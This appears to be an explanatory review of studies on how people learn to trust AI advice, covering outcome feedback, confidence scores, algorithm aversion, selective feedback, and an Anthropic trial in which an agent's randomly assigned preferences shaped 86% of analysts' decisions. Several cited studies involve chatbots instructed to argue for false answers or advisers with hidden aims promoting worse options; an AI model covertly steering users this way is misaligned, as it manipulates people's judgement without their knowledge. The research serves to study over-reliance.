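Outcome feedback shows an overseer which of an AI's past recommendations turned out to be right, information that training and authority do not provide. People can use it to learn how often the AI is right, which helps them decide how often to follow it overall. They can also learn which kinds of answer tend to be wrong, which helps them tell good advice from bad, but this is harder.

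### Advisers with good and bad records

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's track record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, one at a time, and could change their answers. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, even if it was false. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

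The table shows how often people adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, that conversation was about a question they had been unsure of, and the chatbot was right about half the time. In the third, it was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot's advice was always wrong.

| Chatbot's earlier record | Unsure, saw results | Unsure, saw no results | Confidently right, saw results | Confidently right, saw no results |
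|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

When people did not see the results of the chatbot's advice, its record had no detectable effect on how often they followed it (the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). When they did see the results, they followed a chatbot that had failed four times much less often than one that had succeeded four times. Even so, 61% of those who were unsure of their own answer followed a chatbot that had been wrong in every earlier conversation. That group afterwards rated the chatbot's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

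People learned from seeing results which chatbot to believe, but not which of its answers to believe. In the last conversation of the first experiment, participants adopted 76% of the true answers and 82% of the false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot with a perfect record persuaded 96% of the people it gave a false answer to. Participants' accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

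The third experiment shows a drawback of this kind of learning. Participants started its last conversation with the right answer, so every switch was over-reliance. People who had seen the chatbot fail made this mistake less often than people who had seen no results (21% compared with 48%), but people who had seen it succeed made it more often (67% compared with 38%). It is reasonable to defer to a source that has been right four times out of four, but doing so makes people more likely to be misled when a good system makes a rare mistake.

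Jones and colleagues conclude that reliance on chatbots starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors. In the fourth experiment, where everyone saw results, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, people adopted the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. By the last conversation, reliance was 90% for a chatbot with a perfect record, which was not a significant increase, and 55% for one that had been right half the time. However, the early advice in this comparison was true more often than the later advice. When the researchers compared conversations in which the advice was equally likely to be true, a perfect record raised reliance on the chatbot from 74% to 90%. A good record can therefore increase reliance, though people start out so willing to follow the chatbot that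 there is little room for an increase.

People who saw no results still noticed some errors. The early conversations in the third experiment covered questions they felt confident about. When the chatbot argued against their view, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true, but only 48% of the time if it was false. Yet they went on to follow the always-wrong chatbot as readily as the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

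This ability to reject false claims depended heavily on what people already knew. Across the four experiments, people who were 90% confident in their first answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument against it than a false one. For people who were 50% confident, the gap was about 1 point. People who consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer are closer to the 50% group.

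The experiments were short, with five conversations that typically lasted a minute or two, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. The chatbot was also set up to persuade them of whatever answer it had been given, so it deliberately argued for wrong answers. An ordinary chatbot might argue less persuasively for its unintentional mistakes.

### Correcting misleading confidence scores

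People can learn more from results if each answer comes with a clue to whether it is right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), that clue was an AI's confidence score. The study showed 200 people 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. For each one, the AI named the colour with the most dots and stated its confidence, and the participant judged whether it was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the animation was no help. Participants had to learn what the scores meant from the feedback after each judgement.

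The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment, but the scores meant different things. In the overconfident version, for example, a score of 50% usually meant that the answer was wrong.

| Version | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Judged correctly, trials 1–10 | Judged correctly, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
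| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the standard version, the share of right answers they accepted rose from 72% to 90%, while the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% to 18%. This raised d′, a measure of discrimination, from 0.63 to 2.20. In the reversed version, people were initially more likely to believe the wrong answers than the right ones, and d′ rose from −0.44 to 1.00.

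People given the reversed version differed in how well they did, which the group's average does not show. In that group, 44% got no more than 60% of their last 20 judgements right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, these people treated high and low scores much alike. They had stopped believing that a high score meant a right answer, but had not learned that it meant a wrong one.

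The scores in this experiment were far more informative than most real ones. Someone who knew exactly what the scores meant could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, whereas the unprompted hedges in Sadi and colleagues' study were barely better than chance at identifying errors. Users can learn from experience to read 90% as 70%, but experience can't help them use scores that don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

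### One step of learning

Li and Steyvers used a simple mathematical model to describe how people's reading of the scores changed. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A confidence of 50% has log-odds of 0, and one of 90% has log-odds of log 9, or about 2.20. The model is:

Log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

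The number b is the user's baseline trust. If b is above 0, she thinks the AI is right more than half the time when it states 50% confidence. The number w is her sensitivity to the confidence scores. If w is 0, she ignores them, and if w is below 0, the higher the score, the less she trusts the answer.

After each result, the user compares what happened with what she expected. The prediction error is 1 minus her perceived accuracy if the AI was right, and 0 minus her perceived accuracy if it was wrong. She then adjusts both numbers:

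New b = b + learning rate × prediction error

New w = w + learning rate × prediction error × log-odds of stated confidence

Li and Steyvers estimated that people began with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69. If a user with these values sees an answer marked 90%, the log-odds of her perceived accuracy are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20, or 2.12, so she thinks the answer has about an 89% chance of being right. If the answer is wrong, her prediction error is −0.89. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18, b then falls to 0.44 and w to 0.34, and she thinks the next answer marked 90% has about a 76.5% chance of being right.

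The same error changes how she reads other scores. Her estimate for an answer marked 50% falls from 65% to 61%. Her estimate for one marked 10% rises from 29% to 43%, because she now thinks the scores matter less.

If the answer had been right, her estimate for a score of 90% would have risen by only about 1 point instead of falling by almost 13. She expected the AI to be right, so she would have learned little from a success, and the larger fall after an error is not an overreaction. If the AI is right as often as she expects, many small increases and a few large falls cancel out on average. This pattern also fits Jones and colleagues' finding that reliance starts high and mostly moves down.

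The formula uses a single learning rate for simplicity, but Li and Steyvers estimated separate rates for b and w, and for right and wrong answers. After an error, people who mastered the reversed scores changed w at a learning rate of 0.50, compared with 0.015 for those who failed to learn. The two groups adjusted their baseline trust at similar speeds, so those who failed were not ignoring the feedback altogether.

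### When errors drive people away from a better model

Feedback can also leave people worse off. In the 2015 experiments that made algorithm aversion widely known, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to act as admissions officers and predict from applications how well business students had done. One group first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts with the actual results, a second made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten students.

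The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's. Among participants who saw both sets of forecasts in the first experiment, the model was off by 23.1 percentiles on average and the participants by 26.7. In a task about airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw that the model's were more accurate. They were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. In one of the four experiments that made this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance once the researchers counted only the people who had seen the model do better.

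Confidence ratings from the first experiment help explain the choice. On a five-point scale, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 and in themselves at 2.70, correctly favoring the model. People who had seen both the model's performance and their own gave ratings of 2.63 and 2.66. Seeing the model's errors had lowered confidence in it, but seeing their own larger errors had hardly affected people's confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in both chose their own forecasts.

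In both these studies and the newer experiments, where people needed to see errors to stop relying on bad advice, people who saw errors relied less on the advice. That helped them when the chatbot was always wrong and hurt them when the model was better than they were. To respond well, a user has to compare the AI's accuracy with her own. In the worked example, the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy fell to 76.5%, but she should still follow the AI if she would be right only 60% of the time alone. Li and Steyvers' model describes how she estimates the AI's accuracy but not how she compares it with her own, which is the step Dietvorst and colleagues' participants got wrong.

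The participants also differed in how they could use what they learned. Those judging the dots could accept high-scoring answers and reject low-scoring ones. The admissions officers, like the participants in the later test-score experiments, had to choose one method in advance for all the students, so if they lost confidence in the model, they could only reject it entirely.

The forecasting task also made the model look worse than it was. The model predicted exact percentiles and was almost never exactly right, so participants saw it miss nearly every time. They had to work out for themselves whose misses were smaller across 15 results. A running total for each side would have made the comparison easier, but the experiments did not test one. Follow-up experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues gave only weak evidence that letting people adjust the forecasts softens their reaction to errors.

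People's opinion of their own ability also affected how often they chose the model. In one experiment, some participants earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others faced stricter rules. The easier target made people more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and they chose the model less often.

### Results that the user never sees

Jones and colleagues, like Li and Steyvers, showed people either every result or none. At work and at home, people often see only the result of the option they chose, which is called selective feedback. A driver who ignores a recommended route finds out how long her own route took, but not how long the recommended one would have taken. The problem does not arise when a question has only two possible answers, because a person who learns that her answer was wrong also learns that the AI's different answer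 was right.

Selective feedback can sustain a false belief indefinitely. Suppose a user chooses well 60% of the time on her own and believes that an AI does so 40% of the time, when its true rate is 70%. Statisticians often represent such a belief as a Beta distribution. Beta(2,3) has an average of 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%, and treats her as having already seen the AI be right twice and wrong three times. Each new success adds 1 to the first number, and each failure adds 1 to the second.

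If she always refuses the advice and never sees how it would have turned out, her belief stays at Beta(2,3). Her refusals seem sensible to her because she thinks she is the better judge. If she follows 20 recommendations and 14 of them are right, her belief becomes Beta(16,9), with a mean of 64%, and she has reason to rely on the AI.

She would need about ten recommendations, seven of them right, to raise her estimate of the AI's accuracy to her own 60%. By her initial estimate, following those ten would lead to two fewer good decisions than relying on her own judgment. In fact, it would lead to one more on average. She can't know this before she tries, so a period of following the AI on low-stakes decisions may be worth more than it seems.

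Too much trust is easier to correct than too little. A user who initially thinks the AI is right 80% of the time will follow its advice, and will see the bad results if it is right only half the time. Selective feedback of this kind therefore tends to preserve under-reliance more than over-reliance.

It also makes early bad luck matter more. Suppose another user, who is also right 60% of the time, starts with a Beta(2,1) belief about the same AI, which puts its expected accuracy at 67%. She follows its first recommendation, which has a 30% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, her estimate falls to 50%, so she goes back to her own judgement and sees no more of the AI's results. The people who abandoned Dietvorst and colleagues' model would be in the same position if they could see only the results of the method they had chosen.

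In other decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, the user's action determines which outcomes go unobserved, regardless of who suggested that action. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) mentions college admissions as another case. Over-reliance can persist in such decisions too. If an AI recommends rejecting 100 applicants, 30 of whom would have succeeded, admissions staff who follow all its advice will see none of those 30 mistakes.

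The college could estimate the AI's error rate by admitting ten of the 100 at random, expecting about three to succeed and seven to fail. Admitting the ten most promising applicants would lead to fewer failures but give a misleading estimate, because they would probably do better than the other 90. None of the experiments described here tested whether people learn better with random checks like these.

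### Agreement as a substitute for results

A user who sees no results may judge an AI by how often it agrees with her. This can work if she is usually right. For questions with two possible answers, if she is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, then:

Chance of agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

Suppose a user and an AI answer two-choice questions and make errors independently. If the user is right 90% of the time, she will agree with an AI that is also right 90% of the time on 82% of questions, and with one that is right half the time on only 50%, so agreement is a useful clue to the AI's accuracy. If she is right only half the time, she will agree with any AI on half the questions, however accurate it is.

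Without feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' study learned nothing about the chatbot's accuracy, possibly because they could not infer it from how often the chatbot agreed with them. The researchers chose the early questions so that each participant had got half of them wrong, and had the chatbot agree with the participant on half of them. The rate of agreement was therefore the same whether the chatbot was always right or always wrong. Agreement would be more informative in subjects that people know well.

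Lu and Yin tested how people use this clue by varying agreement while keeping the AI's accuracy the same. In their first experiment, 301 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. They made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction and could then change their own, but never learned who was right. The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about, and the majority of those people had been right on 14 of them.

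| AI's agreement with the majority | Majority's 6 errors that the AI got right | Majority's 14 right answers that the AI got wrong | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| 70% | 3 | 3 | 70% |
| 40% | 6 | 6 | 70% |

Participants then judged ten harder cases, on which all three AIs gave identical advice. Those whose AI had agreed with them the most followed this advice more often than those whose AI had agreed the least, and they thought their AI was more accurate, competent and reliable. Agreement increased reliance on both right and wrong advice.

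The AI that people trusted most was potentially the least useful to them. It repeated all six of the majority's errors, while the AI that agreed with people least could have corrected them all. To benefit from those corrections, people would have needed to know when to defer to it, and nothing in the experiment indicated this. Still, users who choose advisers by agreement will tend to choose ones that make the same mistakes they do.

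In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Those told 80% then relied on the AI more, and earlier agreement with the AI had no significant overall effect. This pattern was similar for right and wrong advice. Judging the AI by its accuracy is better than judging it by agreement, but an overall score can't show which answers to refuse.

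When the AI was 80% accurate, people who had often agreed with it still rated it as more competent, but they did not follow it more. They followed it slightly less, though this could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with an accurate AI realised that they were bad at the task. The summary of the AI's results may have worked partly as feedback on their own performance.

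A third experiment tested whether people's confidence when they agree or disagree with an AI affects how much they rely on it. Confident disagreement made them rely on it less, but only if they had also felt confident when they agreed. The researchers suggest that people treat a confident disagreement as an obvious mistake by the AI. To make the groups comparable, the researchers excluded 94 of the 402 participants based on how often they had agreed with the AI, so this result is less secure than one from the full randomised groups.

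### Late and noisy results

Even when results arrive, they may be too late or too ambiguous for users to learn much from them. Jones and colleagues give financial, dietary and career advice as examples of slow feedback, and note that success in a job application depends on many things besides the advice. Some questions are never answered.

Ambiguous results make good and bad advisers look more alike. Suppose one AI is right 80% of the time and another 50%, but luck makes a fifth of the results misleading, so that good advice appears to fail and bad advice appears to succeed. The better AI will seem right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the other will still seem right 50% of the time. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, so a user needs roughly three times as many results to tell them apart with the same certainty.

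It takes longer still to learn where an AI is weak. Suppose an AI is right in 98% of ordinary cases but only 60% of an unusual kind that makes up a tenth of the work. In 50 decisions, the user will see about five unusual cases, with two errors among them, and about one error elsewhere. Three mistakes spread over weeks of work are easy to put down to chance, and the user may not notice that two of them involved the same kind of case.

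By then the AI may also have changed. Jones and colleagues switched from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. When arguing for a false answer, GPT-4.5 had sometimes stopped defending it, more often if the participant had disagreed from the start. GPT-5 never stopped in 702 conversations. A user who had learned to test doubtful claims by arguing with the chatbot would have needed a new method.

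More detailed records do not necessarily help. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes a study by You et al. in which people favoured an algorithm's advice less when they saw its past performance as a series of numbers instead of an average. You et al. attributed this to the extra mental effort. The result also resembles Dietvorst and colleagues' finding, since a series of numbers shows each error.

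### Practice on questions with known answers

If real work provides too little feedback, an organisation can have people practise on old cases whose outcomes it already knows. They then see every result right away, including the results for advice they rejected. Practice can also show people how good their own judgement is.

*Are You Really Sure?* compared three ways of matching people's confidence to their accuracy. In an experiment without AI, 241 people predicted whether various Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Some had to think of reasons their prediction might be wrong, some could bet on it, and some first practised on 20 cases with known answers. The last group learned after each practice case whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

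Thinking of opposing reasons and practising with feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy than no help did, while betting did not. People found thinking of opposing reasons more demanding. Those who received no help rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in either successful group did, although it was less appropriate. People who misjudge their own ability may therefore see no need for practice.

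The researchers then tested whether practice with feedback improved the use of AI advice. The 117 participants made predictions with an AI that was right 75% of the time and stated its confidence accurately. Those who had practised sided more often with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They showed less under-reliance and made more accurate final decisions, but over-reliance did not fall significantly.

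Much of this gain may have come from people getting better at the task. Those who had practised were already more accurate before seeing the advice, and the study counted a wrong final answer as under-reliance whenever the AI had been right, so better first answers alone could have reduced under-reliance. In cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. When the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right, people who had practised made more errors than those who had not, because they were more inclined to side with whoever was more confident.

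He and colleagues found that practice can help some people and harm others. They gave 249 people logical reasoning questions with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. Some participants went through a tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained any mistakes, which made their view of their own performance more accurate. People who had overrated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately and performed worse.

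One explanation the researchers offer is that people who discovered they were better than they had thought also came to see themselves as better than the AI. Their estimates of their own ability had become more accurate, but their comparisons with the AI had not. A tutorial that reported the person's and the AI's scores on the same questions would let people compare the two, though only on average across those questions.

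Teaching people where an AI fails is a more direct way to improve discrimination. In a study by Chiang and others, cited by He and colleagues, a brief lesson explained that a model may perform differently on different kinds of data. The lesson reduced over-reliance on the model's predictions for cases unlike those in its training data. Before giving a more specific lesson, someone has to check the AI on enough cases with known answers to reveal a pattern in its errors.

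## Advice that no outcome can check

Practice on old cases works only if someone knows the right answers. Many requests for advice involve judgement calls, where the evidence supports more than one answer and the choice depends on the person's priorities and assumptions. For example, an analyst might be deciding how to measure a farm's productivity, or someone who has quarrelled with their partner might be deciding whether to talk about it now or wait.

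Over-reliance and under-reliance are defined against a right answer, so they and the measures built on them do not apply directly when both options are defensible. In *Who's Aligned to Whom* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin therefore ask instead how far people let an AI's preferences settle decisions that are supposed to be theirs.

When no outcome can show whether advice was good, some researchers decide in advance which option is best. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues wrote dilemmas about purchases and personal troubles, each with one option designed to be the best and three designed to be worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points on purchases and 20 on personal troubles. Between 76% and 87%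 of participants still called these advisers helpful, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of whether advice is right. This method works only if the option the researchers designed to be best really is better than the others.

Advice could also be judged against the user's own values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) builds three AI advisers from each participant's value profile. One matches both the decision those values favour and the reasons for it, one matches only the decision, and one matches only the reasons. But a profile can be incomplete, and advice can change the values it is judged against. Anthropic, which studied 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude, gives the example of a chatbot telling someone to put self-protection before communication in a relationship, which may displace values the person really holds. It found potential for severe loss of independent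 judgement in only about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations.

### Setting the agent's preference by coin flip

Herdağdelen, of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and two co-authors at Anthropic ran a randomised trial that did not depend on a right answer. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what, to analyse data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The task came from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The practitioners had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it.

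The task included five decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels of productivity | Changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
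| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. Participants did not know this. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, the agent's hidden instructions were to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

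Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the four analytical decisions. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched it about half the time. The researchers measured its influence as follows:

Effect of the agent's preference = share choosing option A when the agent favoured A − share choosing option A when it favoured B

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
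| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below .001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | .069 |
| Recommendation at odds with the participant's own estimate | 23 points | .110 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 points | below .001 |

If nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the first row implies that 72 of every 100 analytical decisions would have been reversed if the coin had landed the other way. The other 28 would have stayed the same, and about half of those matched the agent by chance, so 86 matched it in total.

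The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and could be due to chance. The agent may still have influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions, because the choice of measure and method affects the estimate it is based on. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst could therefore ignore the agent's view on whether to keep the service and still reach a conclusion that the agent's earlier preferences had largely determined.

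The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. This small weakness matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but the 82% figure needs replication.

### Why a right to refuse was not enough

The participants were in charge of the analysis, understood the methods and could have asked for an option other than the agent's at any time. But in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

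People can't deliberately reject one option for another they haven't considered. They usually override advice because something looks wrong, and here nothing did. The agent's code ran and its arguments were honest. A second reviewer looking for mistakes would have had the same difficulty. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents different prior beliefs, logged how they analysed data, and found that they tended to select final analyses that suited those beliefs. Ordinary methodological review can show that an analysis is valid, but it often can't show that someone chose it from several valid ones because of its result.

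Already having a view only partly protected participants from the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with the side they had taken, they switched 60% of the time. The effect was 53 points, which implies that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed with them, so ordinary changes of mind explain little of the switching.

The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The trial had 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between novices and veterans. Expertise seemed to help in a task where work could be invalid. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely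 to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's work. Experts' ability to spot errors may help less when neither option is wrong.

### Persuasion or indifference

The trial doesn't show whether the agent persuaded people or they just went along with it. Someone who thinks weighting farms equally is about as good as weighting them by production loses little by accepting the agent's suggestion. If some participants felt this way, the 86% figure partly reflects their indifference. Indifference explains the 60% who switched sides less well, although some of them may not have held their first view strongly.

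When participants had to justify their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. This doesn't show that the arguments persuaded them, because people who had gone along without much thought and then needed a reason would do the same. Researchers might separate the two groups by later asking participants to make the same kind of decision on new data without the agent. Those who had been persuaded should tend to apply the arguments again.

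Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in any of their explanations, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have been aware of its influence, since people asked why they chose a method usually explain its merits without mentioning who suggested it. They also recalled most of their decisions accurately. But a manager who read these explanations could not have known that most of the analytical decisions stemmed from a coin flip, and asking the analysts whose recommendation it was would not have helped much.

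People also overlook influences on their judgement that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. Experienced estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

Deference is not necessarily a failure. IT之家 reports that analyses done with the agent took a median of 65 minutes and 6% had serious flaws, compared with 90 minutes and 55% for those done without AI. The coin flips randomised the agent's preferences, so they don't support this comparison with unaided work, but a gap that large suggests that refusing the agent's help altogether would have been a mistake. An analyst can benefit from the agent's code and still decide for herself what to measure.

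The trial involved one task with synthetic data, and participants knew the methods but not the subject. Almost a third had two years' experience or less in data analysis. The agent was also instructed to take a side, unlike an ordinary agent. But without those instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. That default could matter more than the assigned preferences did, because it pushes all analysts the same way, whereas preferences assigned by coin flip push them in different directions. Ten teams using the same model might reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation.

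### Testing how far a recommendation holds

Vardi and Sedoc propose judging the recommendation itself when there is no right answer to compare it with. They would judge it by its epistemic warrant, which is how widely it is supported, both for the question asked and for reasonable variations of it. Warrant can't be observed directly, so they estimate it by asking a language model many versions of a two-option question and noting when its preference reverses. They call the result a reliance certificate.

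Take the question of whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The certificate depends on the first kind of test that the recommendation fails:

| Test | Example | Certificate if the preference reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | The same words, ten more times | No warrant |
| Reword it without changing the decision | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
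| Narrow it | Engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Widen it or move to a related case | High-school students | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes every test is well justified. If the model recommends a laptop for college students in general but a tablet for art students, its advice is only conditionally justified, and the user knows to ask whether the student studies art.

The certificate may not match the model's stated confidence. Two models stated 100% confidence in their advice on whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Both changed their preference when asked again or in different words, so they received no warrant. Claude Haiku 4.5 stated only 45% confidence in its advice on whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its recommendation passed every test.

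To test the certificates, Vardi and Sedoc compared them with the answers of people who had not seen the models' recommendations. Across 100 questions, people agreed with one another more when a model's recommendation had stronger warrant, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the seven models. The correlation was close to zero for the smallest Llama model. They also used 40 questions that experts had already sorted into the four categories. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, matched the experts' category on 60% of these questions, and GPT-4.1 nano did so on 30%. Guessing would match 25%.

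Many people can agree on a poorly supported answer because they share a prejudice or lack the same information. When asked whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, people split 12 to 10, while both Claude models' recommendations had strong warrant. The recommendations reflected either information that many participants lacked or a firm preference with little basis, and the certificate can't show which.

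The proposal's main weakness is that the certificate, like confidence measured by repeated answers, can't detect a consistent bias. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything. The agent in the Anthropic trial, left to its defaults, would probably do well when someone repeated the question, even though both options were defensible. The tests also cover only some possible variations, so a certificate can miss a case in which the advice would change. The designer also decides which variations are reasonable.

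Vardi and Sedoc tested the certificates, but not their effect on users. It is unknown whether people would defer less to a recommendation with no warrant, or would take "strong warrant" as a reason not to think the advice through.

### Substitutes for outcomes

Randomly varying which option an AI favours is the best-tested way to measure deference on judgement calls. It doesn't require a right answer or the user's first opinion, and people can't distort the result by misremembering how they decided. It works better for groups than for individuals, because a person who ignored the AI completely would still match all four of its analytical preferences one time in 16. A firm would need many decisions from each employee to tell who was deferring.

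The measure also has no target value. An effect of zero could mean that people think independently or that they never read the advice, and a large effect could be harmless if nobody cares about the decisions. An organisation using the measure at work would have to confirm that both options were acceptable and decide whether to tell staff that the tool's recommendations were sometimes random. Telling them might change how much they deferred to the tool. Nobody has yet reported such a test in a workplace.

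Recording the user's view before the agent gives advice shows whether the user then changed their mind, which the certificate and the user's later explanation do not show. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own. The trial did not test this, because participants chose whether to give their view first, and those who did may have had stronger views. Experiments on questions with right answers have had mixed results on whether answering first makes people more independent. On a judgement call, an agent that insisted on hearing the analyst's opinion first might also get an arbitrary answer that the analyst then felt bound to defend, because many of the analysts probably had no opinion when the agent gave its preference.

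Herdağdelen and colleagues also propose that agents make the best case for each option. Here too, the studies used tasks with right answers, and showing people the evidence for and against several options had mixed results. Listing two options is not enough if the agent argues well for one and only mentions the other. One could check for this by giving both arguments to readers who don't know which option the agent prefers and seeing whether they can guess.

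Somewhat closer evidence comes from two 2026 studies, one by the University of Washington and one by Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Both studied interfaces that show users the choices an agent made without being asked. Showing these choices reduced deference and led people to consider more alternatives, but took extra time or mental effort, according to Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated article. Neither study involved real stakes or compared the display with an agent that asked questions first. In interviews for the Google DeepMind study, 10 of 12 people said they watched agents to catch errors, yet 11 turned to something else while the agent worked.

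Because this kind of attention takes effort, Herdağdelen and colleagues recommend that teams decide in advance which decisions need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them. The farming cooperative's choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost would be a good candidate, because it depends on whether the members care more about output or profit. The board could make that choice before anyone opened the data or asked the agent.
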